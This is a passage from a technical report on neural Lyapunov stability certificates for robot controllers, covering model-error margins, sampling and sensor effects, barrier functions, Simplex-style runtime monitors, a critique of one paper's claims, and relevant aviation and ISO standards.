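| Path following | 0.1 radians per second of turning | 2.5% of steering range either way | 0.2 | 62.1% | 50.6% |
| Third-order test system | 0.1 | 0.5% of input limit | 0.5 | 39.8% | 0.12% |
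| Cart-pole | 0.021 N of friction | 0.03% of force limit | 0.05 | 5.4% | 0.19% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.003 m/s² of sideways wind | 0.03% of gravity | 0.12 | Not given | Not given |
| SCARA robot arm | 0.025 N at the tip | Weight of 2.5 grams | 0.24 | Not given | Not given |

The regions are much larger than those from LQR, but the tolerated disturbances become very small for the larger systems. The cart-pole's friction coefficient is 0.001, and a light breeze could push a real quadrotor harder than the allowed wind. The method can verify a robust condition in six and eight dimensions, but the margins are not yet large enough to cover typical errors in a robot model.

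Wei and colleagues also simulated 200 trajectories per system from the edge of the certified region. The pendulum settled within 0.05 of upright after 9.7 seconds on average. The proof guarantees only that it ends up in a sublevel set that contains a ball of radius 0.3, equivalent to a tilt of 17°.

The verifier's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ further weakens the guarantee for three systems. For the quadrotor and the arm, ω(x) is 10⁻⁶‖x‖, which exceeds the tolerance only where ‖x‖ is above 1. If a run ended by using this tolerance, it proved a strict decrease only at distances greater than 1 from the equilibrium. For the cart-pole, the corresponding distance is 0.1, twice the radius of the excluded ball.

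The method can also cover an inaccurate model if its error has a known bound. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is then only as reliable as that bound. If the bound holds with 99% probability, so does the certificate. For an uncertain constant, such as a mass known to within 10%, the verifier can check the condition over the whole range. If the constant enters the equations linearly, checking the two ends is enough.

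### From the proof to a running controller

The margin rule also covers many differences between the controller in the proof and the one on the machine. Three constants convert these differences into model error. Let B be the most that dx/dt can change per unit of input, L the most that the controller's output can change per unit of state, and s the state's highest speed in the domain.

| Gap | Error it adds, at most | What closes it |
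|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval h | BLsh | A limit on h, or a discrete-time proof with an exact step |
| Delay τ | BLsτ | The longest measured delay, or a model that includes past inputs |
| Sensor noise up to n | BLn | Calibration against a more accurate instrument |
| State-estimation error up to e | BLe | A proved bound on e, or a V that includes the error |
| Quantised weights that change the output by up to q | Bq | A bound on q over the domain, or a proof for the quantised network |
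| Unmodelled contact | Often no useful limit | A region free of contact, or a model of the impact |

These errors add up. The running example becomes a controlled system if the plant is dx/dt = x³ + u and the controller is u = −x. Then B and L are both 1, and s is at most 2 on [−1, 1]. A model error of 0.05, sensor noise of 0.03 and a delay of 0.01 together give ε = 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1. For this ε, the first table gives the range from 0.101 to 0.946.

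**Sampling and delay.** A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it for a time h until the next update. The state moves by at most sh in that time, which gives the first entry in the table. This estimate is cautious. In the example, h = 0.05 already uses up an error budget of 0.1, but a direct calculation shows that the held input brings every state in (−1, 1) closer to 0 for any h up to 1, and that the loop becomes unstable near 0 only when h exceeds 2. With a pure delay τ and no holding, the loop becomes unstable near 0 at τ = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

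For a steep controller, the estimate can allow very little delay. In the pendulum example from Wei and colleagues, the controller's output can change by 38 N m per unit of state, and the state can change by about 25 units per second. A delay of only 0.1 milliseconds could then change the torque by about 0.1 N m, which is the full allowance for outside torque.

A discrete-time proof avoids this estimate if its model gives the true state after each step. Many models instead use the approximation x + hf(x). In the original running example with h = 0.1, this differs from the exact next state by at most 0.0014 for initial states between −1 and 1, and the proof must allow for that difference. A model can represent a fixed delay exactly if its state includes the inputs that have been sent but not yet applied, but this gives the verifier more dimensions to cover.

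If noise or estimation error makes the controller read x + n instead of x, its output is wrong by at most L times the size of n, where L is a Lipschitz bound for the controller. For the same pendulum, a reading that is off by 0.0026 radians (0.15°) could use up the allowance for outside torque. For the cart-pole, where L is 84, an error of 0.00025 (0.25 mm in the cart's position or 0.014° in the pole's angle) could use up the whole allowance for friction.

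Wei and colleagues suggest filtering the measurements, which reduces noise but adds delay. The filter becomes part of the closed loop, so the proof has to include it. With an observer, persistent noise keeps the estimation error from reaching zero, so the analyst needs a bound on the remaining error. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the result can hold only with some probability.

**Quantised weights.** Small processors often store weights as 8-bit numbers. Suppose the gain of 1 in the example is stored on a scale from −2 to 2 with steps of 1/64. Rounding changes the gain by at most 1/128, so the output changes by at most 0.0078|x|. This error is zero at the origin, and the system is still guaranteed to converge from any starting point with |x| < 0.996.

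Rounding a constant term in a network is worse because it can shift the equilibrium. The controller formula of Yang and colleagues avoids this by subtracting φ(x*) from φ(x), if the machine computes both with the same rounded weights. The weights of V need rounding only if a run-time monitor uses V.

An impact changes velocities almost instantly, and its force may be far larger than any disturbance the proof allows. If an impact moves the state of the running example from 0.5 to 1.2, V jumps from 0.25 to 1.44 and the state then diverges. One remedy is to prove that the certified region contains no state where the machine touches anything. If contact is part of the task, the model must specify the state after an impact, and the verifier must check that V is no higher after the impact than before it. A known limit on the size of the impact also helps. With ε = 0.1, the state still recovers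 from a single impact that moves x by at most 0.2 if |x| was below 0.746 beforehand.

### What hardware tests can measure

Zhou and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, so their results support the methods but do not include a measured value of ε for any machine. Zhou and colleagues list noisy measurements and real systems as future work.

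A hardware experiment could measure the model error by comparing the machine's motion with the model's prediction. Calculating speeds from successive position readings is a poor way to do this. If each reading may be off by 0.001 and the readings are 0.01 units of time apart, the calculated speed may be off by 0.2, twice the error limit of 0.1 used above. Taking readings 0.1 apart reduces the speed error to 0.02 but averages the model error over a longer time.

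Timing a whole run is another way to test the error limit. In the running example, the exact model takes 2.3 units of time to go from 0.9 to 0.2. If the error never exceeds 0.1, the run can take at most 3.6 units, so a longer time would prove the limit wrong. A faster run is consistent with the limit but does not prove it, because the error may be larger at states the run did not visit or on a windier day.

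Tests should start near the edge of the certified region, in several directions, and with the heaviest load and the oldest battery the machine will use. For each run, the experimenters can record the largest difference from the model, the longest delay, any rise in V outside the final neighbourhood, and how close to the equilibrium the machine settles. The largest difference seen in these runs is only a sampled value, so using it as the error bound ε in a proof requires either a limit on how fast the error can change between tested states or a statistical guarantee.

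## Using a certificate in a safety argument for a robot or controller

A stability certificate with a justified error bound shows that a machine ends up near its equilibrium, but not that it avoids obstacles, people or its own mechanical stops on the way there. A safety argument also has to show that the machine avoids them, and that the proof applies to that particular machine, with its software and sensors.

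### Convergence does not prevent a collision

Chang and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov conditions do not ensure safety by themselves, because the state can move far from the equilibrium before it returns. In the spiral system from the section on conditions, where V = x₁² + x₂², the trajectory from (0.9, 0.9) reaches x₁ = 1.18 before it converges, so the machine would hit a wall at x₁ = 1.1.

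The simplest remedy is to lower the certified level c until the whole sublevel set lies inside the safe set, the set of states that involve no hazard. The analyst finds the smallest value of V on the unsafe states and certifies only states where V is lower. Here the wall's nearest point is 1.1 from the origin and has V = 1.21. The start (0.9, 0.9) has V = 1.62, so the smaller region excludes it. A verifier can confirm the result with one extra query by checking that no unsafe state has V ≤ c.

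This remedy also discards harmless states. The starting state (−0.9, −0.9) also has V = 1.62, but its trajectory goes around the far side first, and x₁ never exceeds 1.01.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h recovers some of those states. It is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever h ≥ 0 it satisfies

∇h·f ≥ −γh

for some γ > 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a trajectory that starts with h ≥ 0 never reaches an unsafe state. The function V has to decrease, whereas h only has to avoid decreasing too fast. A barrier function therefore proves that a machine avoids a hazard but not that it converges.

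In the running example, dx/dt = −x + x³, suppose every state below −0.5 is unsafe. The largest safe sublevel set of V = x² is [−0.5, 0.5]. With h = x + 0.5 and γ = 1, the barrier condition becomes −x + x³ ≥ −x − 0.5, or x³ ≥ −0.5, which holds for every x ≥ −0.5. If the analyst has also certified [−0.9, 0.9] with V, trajectories that start in [−0.5, 0.9] stay there and converge to the origin. The barrier function widens the usable region from 1 to 1.4.

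When the plant has an input that the controller can choose, a control barrier function h requires only that some allowed input satisfy the barrier condition at each state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) covers these functions together with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a controller can still avoid the unsafe set. If h is a neural network, it needs the same kind of proof as the Lyapunov function V, including the margin for model error.

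Both remedies require the hazard to be expressed as a set of states. If a pendulum's state includes only its angle and speed, it cannot describe a person walking through the workspace. The analyst must either add the person's position to the state or choose a safe set that keeps the pendulum within an area free of people, for example a fenced one.

### The links in the argument

The safety argument combines six claims. The table lists evidence for each one and what a reviewer should ask to see.

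| Claim | Evidence | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The certified region contains no unsafe state | A proof that V > c at every unsafe state, or a proved barrier function | The hazard list, with each hazard written as a set of states |
| The machine starts inside the region | A start-up check of V that allows for estimation error | The sensor error bound, and a log of refused starts |
| The model bounds hold | Measured errors, plus a reason why untested conditions are no worse | The worst run, and the loads and wear that the tests covered |
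| The deployed code is the verified code | Matching checksums for the weights, and matching outputs on many states | A build record that links the proof's files to the machine's |
| The proof is sound | A second verifier, or an independently checked proof log | The exact formula, domain, exclusion and tolerance |
| The system detects departures | Tests with deliberately injected faults | The longest detection delay, and what the machine does next |

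The start-up check needs a stricter threshold than c, because the computer has only an estimate of the state. In the running example with c = 0.49, the true state must lie within 0.7 of the origin. If the estimate may be off by up to 0.02, the estimate must lie within 0.68, so the check should accept only estimates with V ≤ 0.462.

Formal verification addresses the fifth claim and part of the first. If each of the six claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 6%. A better prover reduces only the part of that risk that comes from what it checks. Extra effort may be better spent on the model bounds, which are usually based on a limited set of tests.

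The build record must also cover changes to the system. A new payload, a retrained controller or a different number format changes the closed loop, so someone has to show that the old proof still applies or produce a new one.

Assurance engineers already have general methods for writing such arguments. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts one of them, AMLAS, from supervised learning to controllers trained by trial and error. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. A Lyapunov function could support the claim that the vehicle reaches the goal, and a barrier function could support the claim that it avoids collisions.

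### What each kind of evidence allows an engineer to say

All three kinds of evidence exist for the planar quadrotor that Li and colleagues tested in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, and each kind supports a different claim in the safety argument.

| Evidence | Strongest justified sentence |
|---|---|
| Formal proof on the thin band from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001 | In the continuous-time model, a quadrotor that starts with V ≤ 0.2 never leaves that set. |
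| A PGD search that found no counterexample | A search of the stated size found no state between the inner and outer levels where V fails to decrease. |
| Simulation alone | All N simulated flights from random starts in the proposed region reached hover. |

The proof is the most useful of the three for avoiding collisions. If the set V ≤ 0.2 contains no obstacle, the model quadrotor can never hit one after starting there. The PGD result justifies calling the larger region a candidate, but not certified. If a longer search also found no counterexample, the safety argument could report a more thorough search, but the region would still be uncertified.

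If the N starting states were independent and the designers fixed the controller beforehand, the sentence about simulations can also include the 3/N bound on the failure rate from the section on samples. It should also state how long the simulations ran.

For the pendulum with the stronger motor, the proof covers the whole band between the inner and outer levels. This justifies the fuller claim that, in the continuous-time model with torque limited to 8.15 mgl, every trajectory from the certified region enters the inner set and stays there. The proof does not show that these trajectories converge to the upright position.

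None of these sentences is about a physical machine. To apply the pendulum sentence to hardware, the engineer has to prove the decrease condition with a margin for model error and add "provided that the model error never exceeds ε" to the sentence.

### Checking V while the machine runs

A certificate can also help supervise an unverified controller. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A monitor computes V at each new state estimate and switches to a simpler, certified fallback controller when V gets too close to the certified level. V must be a Lyapunov function for the closed loop with the fallback controller, because that controller has to bring the machine back to equilibrium.

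The switching level has to be lower than the certified level because the state keeps moving until the fallback takes over. The running example is the plant dx/dt = x³ + u under the fallback u = −x, with a certified region of |x| ≤ 0.7. The main controller may apply any input from −1 to 1, so the state's speed within the region is at most 0.343 + 1 = 1.343. If checking and switching together take up to 0.05 units of time, the state can move by up to 0.067 before the fallback takes over. With a sensor error of up to 0.02, the monitor must switch once the estimated state is about 0.61 from the origin. This puts the switching level at V = 0.37, compared with the certified level of 0.49.

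Switching is safe under the following conditions:

1. The state is still inside the fallback's certified region when the fallback takes effect, even with the longest delay and the largest sensor error.
2. That region lies inside the safe set.
3. The fault that triggered the switch has not damaged anything the fallback needs. A broken motor invalidates the fallback's model too.
4. If the fallback has an internal state, such as an observer's estimate, the certified region covers its value at the moment of switching.

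The main controller can take over again when V has fallen well below the switching level, say to 0.2 in the example. Without this gap, the two controllers could alternate rapidly. The state would stay in the certified region but might never converge.

A small certified region forces the monitor to intervene often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this for path-following mobile robots. They use several fallback controllers and construct a safe region for the current context while the robot runs. In their tests, the architecture kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations.

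Several fallbacks create a new problem, because switching between two stable closed loops can be unstable. Suppose one fallback gives

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −10x₁ − 0.1x₂

and the other gives

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.1x₂.

Each controller converges from every starting state. But if the first runs from (1, 0) until x₁ = 0 and the second then runs until x₂ = 0, the state reaches about (−9, 0). Repeating the pattern multiplies the state's distance from the origin by about nine every half turn. To prevent this, the monitor should allow a switch only if the state is inside the next controller's certified region. The state then always lies in the active controller's region, and a limit on the number of switches ensures that one controller eventually runs long enough to converge.

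A one-step filter checks a proposed action before the machine carries it out. The filter in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) predicts the next state from the known dynamics and substitutes a verified backup action when the proposed action is unacceptable. If the current state is in the certified set and the backup action always keeps it there, the safety argument applies at every step. Each check needs only a few network evaluations. But the verifier proves invariance for a ReLU approximation of the closed loop, so the argument covers the real dynamics only if the proof allows for the approximation error.

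If proving the conditions over the whole domain takes too much computation, the monitor can verify them locally. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates which states the system could reach next and checks the certificate only there. In a satellite rendezvous case study, it detected violations with minimal overhead. The machine may already be close to the violation when a check fails, so it still needs a fallback that works from there.

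A monitor on a certified controller can also reveal a false assumption. In the running example, if the model error is at most 0.1, V must fall from 0.25 by at least 0.11 in half a unit of time. If V falls by less than that, after allowing for sensor error, the bound on the model error is wrong. In a tenth of a unit of time, the guaranteed fall is only 0.026, which sensor errors of 0.02 could hide.

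### A learned Lyapunov filter for robot arms

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use V to correct a controller's output at every step. They start from the Slotine–Li controller, a standard method that adapts to unknown quantities such as a payload's mass. A policy trained by reinforcement learning adds an extra torque, and a filter changes the result as little as possible so that

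dV/dt + αV ≤ 0.

For a robot arm, dV/dt = a(x) + b(x)·τ, where τ is the torque, so the filter has an exact formula. It subtracts just enough torque in the direction of b to meet the limit on dV/dt. With the plant dx/dt = x³ + u, V = x² and α = 1, the condition at x = 0.5 is u ≤ −0.375. If the policy proposes 0, the filter outputs −0.375, and if it proposes −1, the filter outputs −1 unchanged. "Safe" here means only that V falls fast enough, because the condition doesn't account for obstacles.

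The table compares the paper's main claims with their support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The filter always has a solution | True if V already falls at the required rate wherever torque cannot affect it, and if torque is unlimited |
| The closed loop is exponentially stable | Proved while the state stays in a bounded set K and the filter's model is exact |
| The filter tolerates model error | Proved with an extra margin, but the margin needs constants that the paper estimates from data |
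| Samples can certify V over K | The printed bound is incorrect, and the paper itself calls its rate vacuous above ten dimensions |
| The guarantees held throughout the tests | With no payload and normal friction, the tracking error was 22.1 radians, against 0.5 for the original controller |

Torque limits matter even in the small example. If |u| ≤ 1, no allowed input meets the filter's condition beyond |x| ≈ 0.83.

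The stability theorem also gives only a weak guarantee over the length of the tests. With the constants given in the paper, the theorem's bound on the distance from the origin starts at 316 times the initial distance. At α = 0.5, the bound takes 23 seconds to fall to the initial distance, but the test runs on the small arm lasted five seconds or less.

The theorem does not apply to the tracking task either. The state x contains both the joint angles q and the tracking errors e = q − q_d, where q_d is the reference motion. If V went to zero, q and e would both go to zero, and so would q_d. But the reference keeps swinging, by up to 0.5 radians for the first joint, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail during sustained tracking. A V that depended only on the tracking errors would avoid this conflict.

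Under the sampling bound, the worst violation in K is at most the average sampled violation plus a term that shrinks as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, the worst violation would be no larger than the average, which is false in general. For V = x² in the running example on [−2, 2], with α close to zero, the average violation is 3.87 and the worst is 24. Replacing the average with the largest sampled violation would avoid this error, but the number of samples needed would still grow exponentially with the dimension.

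In simulations of a two-joint arm with a 0.4 kg payload and normal friction, the filtered policy cut the tracking error from 0.416 to 0.194 radians. Across eight payloads and two friction levels, it beat the original controller in only three of sixteen conditions. The paper's text reports a 32% improvement at 0.2 kg with high friction, but the results table lists an error more than twice the baseline's. The paper also reports 80 runs at 0.4 kg or more without divergence, but the test design includes only 60 such runs.

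Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the failure with no payload partly to the filter. When b is small, the filter needs a large torque to change V. A violation of 0.01 with ‖b‖ = 0.001 leads to a correction of 10 N m, equal to the largest correction the policy itself may make. Their best results also came from a filter without the margin for model error, which the robustness theorem does not cover. In a separate test at 0.4 kg with normal friction, adding the margin raised the tracking error from 0.247 to 0.443 radians, worse than the original controller's 0.417.

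A second simulation used a seven-joint arm with 35 state variables. Tracking was within 1.7% of a controller that knew the exact model, and the filter intervened in about a third of the steps. The paper calls the method a certified safety filter in this setting, although it lists a verified region of attraction as an open problem and says its theorems are not universal deployment guarantees. The experiments support using the filter to improve tracking near the training conditions, but they do not show that it certifies safety.

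### What standards and regulators accept

The closest match to a monitored certificate is an aviation practice for run-time assurance, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes how a drone can use a function that has not gone through normal aviation software assurance. A safety monitor checks the function and switches to a recovery function when the aircraft crosses a trigger threshold. The system covers only the operating conditions that both the monitor and the recovery function cover. ASTM lists the practice as active, and its appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural adaptive flight controller.

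A Lyapunov certificate could provide evidence for the recovery function's coverage, with the threshold set as a level of V. The practice does not mention Lyapunov functions in its scope, definitions or contents list. It requires the monitor and recovery function to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. A neural V inside the monitor therefore needs its own assurance, which is one reason to prefer a simple quadratic V.

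The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. Its September status paper (EASA, 2026) lists questions for authorities to ask, such as where the system may operate, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator detects degradation after deployment. The paper doesn't mention Lyapunov certificates, but a certificate can help answer part of the first two questions for a controller, and a monitor can help with the third.

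EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations, in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the specifications prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, with guidance on reinforcement learning and advanced automation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

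EASA and Collins Aerospace have also tested formal methods on a neural network, which estimated the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. Their 2023 study, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, shows that formal proofs can support certification objectives, but concludes that the tools need to scale better. The network had no closed loop to stabilise, so the study did not test stability proofs.

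EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324, an industry standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI, as under development. The working group aims to publish it by 31 December 2026.

Outside aviation, "stability" in a standard may not mean Lyapunov stability. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. A controller that always outputs zero is perfectly stable in that sense, but it lets an upright pendulum fall. The standard also covers reachability, which is whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states. This is closer to what a barrier function proves. The standard's contents list and definitions do not mention Lyapunov functions.

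ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers functional safety, including the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls. The Simplex architecture divides the work in the same way. A more demanding successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, Part 1 will set requirements for these uses of AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* Part 3, on examples of application, was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026. The published scopes of these documents do not mention Lyapunov certificates.

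Industrial robots must also meet safety standards, mainly ISO 10218, which includes requirements for stopping functions. A certificate does not replace these requirements. If an emergency stop cuts motor power, the proof no longer applies because it assumes the controller is driving the motors. An arm held upright may then fall, so the stop needs its own safety analysis.

EASA's status paper, the ForMuLA summary, and Cirrincione and Fagiolini name no deployed product that relies on a neural Lyapunov certificate. A developer who wants to use such a certificate should therefore reach an early agreement with the regulator about which claim it supports, and present it as one piece of evidence alongside tests, monitoring and conventional safety functions.
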